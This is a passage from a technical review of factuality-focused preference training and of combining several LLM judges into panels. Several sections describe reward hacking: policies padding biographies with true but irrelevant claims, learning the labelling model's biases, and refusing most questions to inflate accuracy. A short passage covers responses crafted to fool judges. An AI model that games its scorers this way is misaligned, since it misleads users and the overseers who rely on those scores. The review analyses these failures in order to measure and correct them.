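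−log sigmoid( β Σ log[π(s)/π_ref(s)] over correct s in A − β Σ log[π(s)/π_ref(s)] over incorrect s in B )

A is the preferred response, B is the rejected one, and s is a sentence. The policy no longer learns to repeat the mistakes in A or to avoid the true statements in B. ANAH-v2, a model that checks individual sentences, supplied the labels for about 8,000 questions. The first two columns below cover 177 new questions of the same kind, and the last two cover biographies, which were not in the training data.

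| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct by ANAH-v2 | Correct by FActScore | Biographies: correct by FActScore | Correct facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% | 16.8 |
| FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% | 15.9 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% | 12.2 |

Mask-DPO gained 28 points when scored by ANAH-v2, the annotator that made its labels, but only 6 when scored by FActScore on the same questions. The scales differ because ANAH-v2 counts sentences and FActScore counts claims, but a gap this wide suggests that the policy partly learned to produce what ANAH-v2 scores as correct. The mask did help, since the scores without it were lower, at 68.4% on ANAH-v2 and 23.4% on FActScore. On biographies, Mask-DPO's precision was only 1.4 points higher than FactTune's, and its biographies contained nearly four fewer correct facts.

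Gu and colleagues unintentionally reproduced the FLAME pilot's finding. When they let the model read a reference document before writing the preferred responses, ANAH-v2 scored the model trained on those responses at 39.4%, ten points lower than before training.

F-DPO starts from preference pairs that people or models labelled for general quality. Such labels can reward confidence over truth. Asked for the capital of Australia, an annotator may prefer a fluent sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra". Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, had GPT-4o-mini mark each response as factual or not. If the preferred response was false and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two. They also changed the loss to

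−log sigmoid( β (m − λ Δh) )

where m is log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − log[π(B)/π_ref(B)], the usual DPO quantity, and Δh is 1 when only the rejected response contains false statements and 0 otherwise. In ordinary DPO, a pair has less and less influence as m grows. With λ at 100, the value they used, a pair with a clear factual difference keeps nearly its full influence until m approaches 100. Pairs in which both responses are factual, or both false, work as before.

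F-DPO produced fewer false responses than ordinary DPO on all seven models tested. For Qwen3-8B, the share of responses with noticeable errors was 42.4% before training, 30.2% after ordinary DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.0% with ordinary DPO, 3.6% with swapping alone, 3.2% with the changed loss alone and 0.8% with both. F-DPO generally reduced errors from their level before training, but in the smallest Gemma model it raised them from 9.8% to 11.6%.

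GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training pairs and judged these results, so a policy that had learned its biases would score better than it should. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because they have fixed answers. On those questions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO. This supports a real improvement, but a proportionally much smaller one than in GPT-4o-mini's judgements, where the same model's error rate fell from 7.2% to 0.8%.

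### What each reward formula favours

Factuality scorers were once impractical as direct rewards because VeriScore took about two minutes per response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running VeriScore's steps in parallel, with 32 GPUs for the checking. A policy can then learn whatever behaviour raises its score, including some odd behaviour that the scoring formulas reward.

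A request for a biography might get four different answers. The short answer makes one correct claim. The full answer makes 20 relevant claims, of which 16 are correct and the evidence contradicts the other four. The padded answer has two facts about the person and 38 true statements about their profession. The last answer is "I don't know".

| Answer | S | T | S / T | S / (T + 1) | S / (T + 1) + 0.1 log(1 + S) | 1 if nothing is contradicted |
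|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Full | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Padded | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.35 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

Precision alone ranks the full answer below the one-claim answer. Adding 1 to the denominator was meant to avoid division by zero, but it also corrects this ranking, because an answer with a single correct claim can score at most 0.5. But at a given precision, more claims then earn a higher reward. This creates an incentive to add claims, and general truths are the easiest to add. Rewarding detail through log(1 + S) strengthens that incentive.

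Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this in an early run. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the policy replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. Their full reward therefore has a third term:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

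Llama 3.1 8B was trained with different weights, and the results were averaged over six sets of factual prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Factuality only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| With detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
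| With relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The "factuality only" row used S / (T + 1), and the number of supported claims rose under it. Its win rate of 43.5% therefore reflects answers that were less relevant, and the experiment does not show how much plain precision shortens answers. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. In the table of four answers, a bonus of 0.1 would not lift the full answer above the padded one. The bonus matters more when the answers in a group have similar precision, because even a small one can then determine which answers the policy learns from.

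The same paper shows this problem in preference pairs too. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose pairs by VeriScore precision, requiring a difference of at least 0.1 and lengths within about 10% of each other. DPO on 3,700 such pairs raised precision to 67.8% but lowered the win rate to 37.8%. Matching the lengths kept the policy from simply writing less, but the labels still didn't account for relevance.

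Credit for abstaining creates a different incentive. KnowRL, a 2026 method for short factual questions, gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the policy's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is less than 1 whenever p is below two-thirds. On hard questions nearly every answer falls below that. When Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL's released model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult trivia, it refused 93.0% of them, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the calculation leaves out refusals. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33, which many users would welcome, but the higher accuracy does not mean that the model knows more.

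### A binary reward and a checklist

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) took a simpler approach. A verifier checks the whole response for contradictions with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any. Claim-by-claim scoring was designed to avoid this kind of all-or-nothing verdict, but it has some advantages for training. Padding a response with true statements cannot increase its reward, and each extra statement is another chance of an error. The verifier also reads the response only once, so scoring was two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

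The formula still favours short answers and refusals, as the last column of the earlier table shows. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims scores 0.60 on average and one with thirty scores 0.21. Only the KL penalty, weighted by β, keeps the policy from exploiting this. In one ablation, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers with β at 0.001, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Chen, Asai and colleagues used 0.003 for their 4-billion-parameter model but 0.001 for their 8-billion-parameter model, so there is no single safe setting.

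Qwen3-8B performed well with those settings. Claims counted as false if the retrieved evidence did not support them, and the results for false claims are averaged over two sets of prompts. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general instructions.

| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
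| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the policy had mostly cut incorrect claims. On PopQA, a set of short questions about less well-known subjects, it declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When the prompt required a best guess, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost the ability to answer.

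The VeriScore reward in this comparison had no relevance term, so the table does not show that a binary reward beats the full formula of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The verifier checks only for contradictions. If the policy invents an award for an obscure chemist and no retrieved page discusses the chemist's awards, the response can still receive a reward of 1. However, training also removed most of the unsupported claims from the biographies, which suggests that the caution the policy learned from contradictions extended to unsupported claims.

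A binary score is less useful for making preference pairs because, for many prompts, every response gets the same score and no pair can be formed. Chen, Asai and colleagues therefore did not try DPO with it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, address both short answers and padding by measuring recall against a checklist of facts. Before training, the original model answers each prompt eight times, and a verifier checks the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, form the checklist. If a new response states six of ten items correctly, contradicts one and omits three, its recall reward is 6/10 and its precision reward on the checklist is 6/7. Most of the padded answer's 40 claims would not be on the checklist, so they would add nothing to either reward. A separate small model scores claims for truthfulness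 without searching for evidence, so training needs no retrieval. The checklist is also consistent with the finding from FLAME, since it includes only facts that the original model could produce.

### The October 2026 reproduction

Each of these projects used its own model, data, scorer and judge, so their gains are hard to compare. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods: FLAME, KnowRL, FactAlign, FAITH and the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they call FactGRPO. FactAlign uses SAFE to label responses and individual sentences as desirable or undesirable. FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, then rewards it for answering if it does and refusing if it doesn't.

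In the first tests, which used each method's original setting, none of the five methods fully reproduced its published results. FLAME improved factuality over standard training, but by 2.6 points rather than the published 5.6. Its claim to preserve helpfulness did not hold, because its win rate was 37.7% rather than the published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model outperformed its starting model, but a retrained version did worse than the model it started from. FAITH showed gains on two of four datasets, and its model never refused a question, although its estimator had marked between 17% and 56% of them as unknown.

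Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with all five methods and graded the results the same way. They measured precision with VeriScore. In the "relevant" column, supported claims that do not address the prompt earn no credit.

| Training | Supported claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
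| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

No method significantly beat the untrained model overall. FAITH had the highest precision because fine-tuning on short quiz answers led it to produce biographies of about three words. FactGRPO's only significant gain was a rise of 0.017 in F1@20 after irrelevant claims were discounted, and this gain disappeared when K increased from 20 to 23.

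The reproduction also found the kind of padding that the formulas predict. Asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model said it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the factuality term. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and its reward rose with the number of such claims. It is less clear that the reward caused them, because 36% was the lowest share among the methods that wrote full answers, and the highest was about 46%. When irrelevant claims were removed, precision on biographies fell by 4 points for FactGRPO and 7 for the untrained model. On a set of general factual instructions, it fell by 15 points for FactGRPO and 13 for the untrained model. The reward evidently fails to discourage padding, but these figures are weak evidence that it added much.

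There are several reasons not to treat the study as a refutation. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and updated only a small set of added weights. Its biography precision rose by 1 point, compared with the published gain of 21, and Amatya and colleagues say that the run tests a tenth of the budget, not the method. The study's version of FLAME learned from answers written by people and by Llama 2 70B, although FLAME's main lesson is that a model should learn factual answers from its own output. Each method had one training run on one 8-billion-parameter model, so nobody knows how much the results would vary. The five methods did not include the binary reward, Mask-DPO or F-DPO.

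The scoring was also uncertain enough to hide moderate gains. Two runs of VeriScore on the same responses extracted identical claims less than half the time. When the researchers checked the biography claims against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%, and FactGRPO's precision went from slightly below the untrained model's to significantly above it.

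Two of the researchers also judged 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The relevance filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed, so the true amount of padding is probably lower than reported.

Wrongly rejected claims are the larger worry for preference labels. Each wrong rejection lowers the precision of a 20-claim response by 0.05, so two are enough to reach the 0.1 margin that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues required between the responses in a pair. A response that adds several true but obscure details can lose to one that states only facts that are easy to find online.

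## Combining several evaluators

A developer who can't repair an unreliable evaluator such as VeriScore may run several others beside it and combine the results, hoping that each catches mistakes the others make. This works well if the evaluators fail on different responses. If each one picks the better of two responses 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 90% of the time. Real evaluators tend to fail on the same responses, so the gains are much smaller and sometimes disappear.

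### Votes, means and minimums

Suppose three LLM judges score three answers to a question about painkiller doses, from 1 to 10.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | First-place votes | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 7.0 | 8 | 5 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
| R | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 6.3 | 9 | 1 |

The majority vote and the median choose R, the mean chooses P and the minimum chooses Q. The best rule depends on why Judge 3 gave R a 1. If R recommends ten times the safe dose and only Judge 3 caught it, the vote labels a dangerous answer as preferred. If Judge 3 misread a decimal point, R may well be the best answer, and both the mean and the minimum let one mistake override two correct scores.

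A vote uses only the order in which each judge ranks the answers, so it doesn't matter if one judge is stricter than another. In a mean, the judge whose scores vary most has the most influence, so a developer may have to rescale the scores before averaging them. Taking the minimum score makes sense when missing a fault does far more harm than discarding a good answer, but a false alarm from any one judge is then enough to lower the result. If five safety classifiers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless responses, independently of one another, 23% of harmless responses will get at least one flag.

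Developers can also use different rules at different stages. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), three judges score each record of an AI agent's actions from 1 to 5, and the record gets the median score. A separate judging pass then compares the two records in each pair, and the pair stays in the dataset only if this comparison ranks them in the same order as their scores.

### Weighting evaluators by reliability

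A weighted vote gives more accurate evaluators more influence. If errors are independent and an evaluator's accuracy is p, its best weight is log(p / (1 − p)). An evaluator that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The more accurate evaluator therefore outvotes two of the weaker ones when both disagree with it, and it is right in 80% of those cases. But measuring p requires gold labels, which are labels already known to be correct.

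The Dawid–Skene model, which dates from 1979, estimates reliability without gold labels. It works in four steps:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at its true label.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how common each label is and how often each judge gives each verdict when a given label is true.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
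4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The model keeps separate error rates for each true label, whereas a single accuracy weight combines them. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 95% of toxic responses but also 40% of harmless ones. A flag then multiplies the odds that a response is toxic by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, while the absence of a flag multiplies the odds that it is harmless by 0.60 / 0.05, or 12.

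*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that the model assumes judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If five of seven judges favour long answers, they will often agree, and the model will count this agreement as evidence of accuracy. It may then give less weight to the two judges without the bias. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) avoids the assumption by modelling the dependence between judges.

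According to *AGORA* (2026), Dawid–Skene also needs several times as many items to match the accuracy of *AGORA*'s method, which learns weights from graded scores. The advantage of these weights over a plain mean grows as the judges differ more in reliability. Because *AGORA*'s method learns only from the judges, it inherits any bias they all share.

### Keeping only the items on which evaluators agree

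A developer can also discard every item on which the evaluators disagree. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did this for the factuality part of *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark that tests reward models. GPT-4o marked each response as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers grouped one accurate response with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose the most accurate of the four. The researchers dropped every item on which the two models disagreed, which removed about 30%. They only spot-checked the remaining factuality items, but checked every mathematics and safety item by hand.

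The effect of such a filter depends on how much the judges' errors overlap. Suppose two judges each pick the better response 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and are right on 94% of those. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 84% of pairs but are right on only 86% of those. A developer who saw only the agreement rate might think the second pair was better.

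*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested a stricter filter on preference pairs for grammar correction, keeping a pair only if all three LLM judges agreed. The judges' verdict matched the human consensus on 24 of 31 kept pairs (77%) and 11 of 19 discarded ones (58%). The samples are so small that the difference could be due to chance. Even if the filter does help, nearly a quarter of the labels that passed it were wrong by human judgement.

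A panel can check existing labels in the same way. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes a method in which several public reward models vote on whether each human label is wrong. The developer then removes or flips the labels voted wrong. Flipping keeps more data, but a mistaken vote then turns a correct label into a wrong one.

### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would be as informative as a given panel. To derive it, let e_j be 1 when judge j is wrong and 0 when it is right. Suppose each of the k judges' errors has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. A φ of 1 means that they err on exactly the same items, and 0 means that their errors are unrelated. The variance of the average error is

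Var( (e₁ + … + e_k) / k ) = (1/k²) × [ kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ² ] = (σ²/k) × [ 1 + (k − 1)φ ]

For n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which is 2.56 for this φ. The first five judges provide 1.95 votes, so the other four add only 0.23. An unlimited number of further judges with the same correlation would add less than 0.4.

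The formula describes how much averaging reduces noise, not how accurate the panel is. Of two panels with 2.18 effective votes each, one could be right 70% of the time and the other 95%. The correlation also includes the effect of item difficulty, since even judges that work quite differently tend to fail on the hardest items.

### Nine judges, two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026). Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 items from each of four datasets.

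In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses which of two explanations better accounts for what happened between two events. For all three datasets, the correct answer is the one most of 100 human annotators chose. In RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, the judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt.

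Kohli simulated nine judges with the same error patterns but independent errors to find out how such a panel would perform. The simulation accounted for difficulty by sorting items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
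| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

The panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the simulation on the first three datasets and nearly 7 points short on RewardBench. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. Removing any one of six judges made the MNLI panel slightly more accurate.

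Unanimous judges were also wrong far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). With independent errors, the rate would be about 0.02%. Keeping only unanimous items would still raise accuracy from 72.0% to 90.9%, but it would discard two-thirds of the data.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did not help much. Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%, raised it on AlphaNLI to 89.5% and barely changed it on the other two datasets. Weighting the votes by accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so the weights could not differ much. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges' errors, raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

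Of the four datasets, only RewardBench involves preference labelling. In AlphaNLI, the judge also chooses between two options but doesn't assess the quality of a response. MNLI and SNLI are closer to the claim checking in factuality scorers. The evidence on preference labels therefore comes mainly from RewardBench, where the panel was 92.7% accurate, so most of the pairs were fairly easy. Kohli chose it over RewardBench 2 because GPT-4o and Claude had supplied some of the newer benchmark's correct answers, which would favour judges from the same families.

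Some of the judges' errors on MNLI and SNLI are debatable. All nine judges missed the correct answer on 51 MNLI items, but on 22 of these fewer than half the human annotators had chosen it. Ambiguity does not explain all of the overlap in the judges' errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Changing the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the output made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason first reduced the number of effective votes on MNLI to 1.94.

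A developer with no labelled data could not have known which judge was best, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify it. On MNLI, the average judge was 67.5% accurate, 4.5 points below the panel, so such a developer would do better with the panel than with a judge picked at random.

In other recent studies, combining judges has brought little or no clear gain over the best single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible panel of three from five strong small judges on deciding whether answers were correct. The best panel scored 89.61%, at three times the cost of the best single judge, which scored 89.55%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median of three or four judges and found no clear gain over the best judge on any of seven datasets.

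### Panels that beat their members

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for panels. Its panel, called PoLL, combined three small models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, each judge decided whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the panel took the majority verdict. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the researchers averaged the judges' scores, because three judges using a five-point scale often produce no majority.

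The first three columns give Cohen's kappa with human judgements. The last gives the correlation between each judge's ranking of chatbots and the ranking based on people's votes.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
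| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

Kohli describes this study as comparing a panel with the average judge, but the panel also beat its best member on three of the four tests. Its lead over that member was very small on the factual questions, at most 0.014. The lead was larger on Chatbot Arena, but that test measures whether a judge ranks whole chatbots correctly. Errors on individual responses can cancel out across 500 prompts, so a better ranking doesn't mean each preference label is more accurate.

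The panel's lead over GPT-4 is also partly due to the prompt. When Verga and colleagues instructed GPT-4 not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 and was less biased, since the individual models tended to overrate their own answers most.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, July 2026) tested a panel of judges on product listings. Each judge read a listing and a claim such as "colour: silver", then marked the claim as correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judges, which scored 12,726 products. The panel was about 95% accurate, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average judge. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, so their 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, calculated as 21 / (1 + 20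 × 0.36).

Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

The panel's lead is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the panel helped decide which answers counted as correct. For 89% of products, the panel's majority matched the label from the program that generated the listing, so the researchers accepted that label without human review. An expert later checked 400 of these labels and disagreed with 3%. Adjusted for the mix of unanimous and split votes, this suggests that the panel got credit for wrong answers on about 2% of all products. To match the panel's accuracy, the best judge would have to be right on roughly 70% of those products, which seems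 unlikely because most judges were wrong on them.

Kohli's panel and this one have similar numbers of effective votes, so that number alone does not determine whether a panel beats its best member. The gap between the best judge and the rest also matters, because a judge that is far ahead, as on SNLI, can be right and still be outvoted. The tasks also differ, because checking a product listing usually has a clear answer and comparing two chatbot responses often doesn't.

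### Thirty-two judges and a toxicity test

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated Kohli's measurement in September 2026 with 32 models from ten developers, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The panel had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, so more judges and newer models did not raise the number above about two.

They also tested toxicity labelling, with a different panel of 32 judges and 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, each rated by at least 50 people. The panel had only 1.68 effective votes, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.58. The researchers chose equal numbers of comments from five levels of toxicity, so the sample had more borderline cases than a policy's responses normally would.

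The same test also shows how well vote shares work as soft labels. If 24 of 32 judges call a comment toxic, a developer might treat 0.75 as an estimate of the share of people who would agree. By average squared error, the panel's estimates were about as close to the raters' actual figures as the average of 1.5 randomly chosen raters. A vote share from 32 judges is therefore a much rougher guide to human opinion than its apparent precision of a few percentage points would imply.

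Li and colleagues then looked for better panels of five or seven judges. They started with the most accurate individual judges and tried every way of replacing one or two of them. Among the panels that were more accurate than the original, they chose the one whose judges differed from human opinion in the most varied ways. Across four datasets and two panel sizes, accuracy rose by 0.10 to 1.10 percentage points and their diversity measure rose by 25% to 56%. The swaps replaced models ranked from 1st to 6th in individual accuracy with models ranked from 15th to 32nd.

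The replacements helped because the strongest models largely repeated each other's votes. On Civil Comments, the original panel of five was 68.5% accurate and the chosen replacement 68.8%, a gain of three comments out of 1,000. The search tested 3,645 panels on those same comments, so some of the accuracy gains may be luck. The gains in diversity are large enough to be more convincing, but a developer would still have to confirm them on new items.

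### Separating quality from shared bias

When judges share an error, their scores tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to quality. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried to detect and correct for this pattern. Their model treats each score as depending on the response's true quality and on one or more hidden influences that affect several judges, such as a preference for longer responses.

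CARE first estimates how strongly each pair of judges' scores is related after accounting for the other judges' scores. It then separates links between particular judges from influences shared across the panel. One version, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest shared influence as quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it. Another, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three roughly independent groups and uses the pattern of scores across them to separate quality from bias.

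The panels had 11 to 20 fairly small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These are the percentages of labels that matched the reference labels:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Mean | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxic or not | 69.1 | 69.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU, better response | 70.1 | 72.6 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8 | 71.7 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
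| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| SHP, preferred reply | 62.6 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Preferred summary | 60.0 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

One of the two versions had the highest accuracy in every row, although another method not in the table reached 73.5% on the safer-response pairs. But CARE-SVD did worse than a simple majority vote on three of the six datasets, and the two versions' accuracy differed by 15 points on SHP. A developer without gold labels would not know from these results alone which version to trust. Dawid–Skene was even less reliable, scoring 4 points above the majority vote on Civil Comments but 15 points below it on both sets of PKU pairs.

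Kohli argues that methods like CARE cannot overcome correlated errors, but did not test these methods. Zhao and colleagues used weaker judges of very different sizes, so weighting probably had more to correct than with Kohli's frontier models. Zhao and colleagues' main comparison also leaves out the best single judge, so CARE may improve on a simple vote without improving on the judge a developer would otherwise have used.

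CARE-SVD assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If every judge favours long answers more strongly than correct ones, the method will treat length as quality. When this might happen, the researchers suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which influence is quality.

CARE-Tensor also gave some protection against responses designed to fool judges. When the whole response was "Thought process:", the majority vote marked it correct 67% of the time, and CARE-Tensor never did. When the response was "Solution", CARE-Tensor reduced the rate only from 56% to 37%.

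### Choosing the members

A developer first needs reliable human labels for a sample of pairs from the current policy. With these labels, the developer can measure how accurate each candidate judge is and how much the judges' errors overlap. The judges' votes alone are not enough to measure either. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes stabilised after 200 to 300 items. The most accurate judge then serves as the baseline, and adding another makes sense only if the panel becomes more accurate on separate pairs that were not used to select it.

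The experiment with 32 judges suggests that weaker judges are worth trying if they make different mistakes. Repeating the same judge adds very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model judged pairs of responses, and its accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Choosing judges from different developers is a reasonable starting point, but their independence has to be measured. In Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini had the most strongly correlated errors, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel.

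A classifier added to a group of LLM judges may make the same mistakes they do, so a developer should not assume that it provides an independent opinion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports 83 items that a specialised scoring model got confidently wrong and on which every stronger LLM judge had given a verdict. The median verdict of three of those judges matched the model's wrong answer on 82 of them. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels.

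Even a majority vote of the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* was less accurate than the small Qwen model trained on human comparisons. Kohli leaves open whether specialist training would make judges' errors less correlated, but calculates that lowering the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise nine judges from 2.2 to 3.5 effective votes.

The panel should also exclude models related to those that wrote the responses. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four open-weight families on the same pairs and found that each favoured its own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel's members altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a panel balanced between families. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, none of the models that produced the responses served as judges.

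The order of the two responses can matter more than the judge's model family. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the responses, 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. Their judges were models from 2024, and stronger models do better, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts. A panel in which every judge sees the responses in the same order can therefore vote confidently for whichever came first. Running each judge in both orders doubles the cost, so with a fixed budget a developer may get better labels from two judges run in both orders than from four run once.

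## How evaluator errors enter the reward model

A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so the evaluator's random errors mostly average out. Systematic errors, such as a penalty on a dialect, stay in the reward however many labels the developer collects.

### Random flips and a one-sided penalty

Suppose 80% of careful readers would prefer response A to response B, and an evaluator reproduces their judgements but flips each label at random with probability e. The label names A as the winner when a reader prefers A and the label survives, or when a reader prefers B and the label flips. If p is the true preference for A, the recorded preference is

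p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

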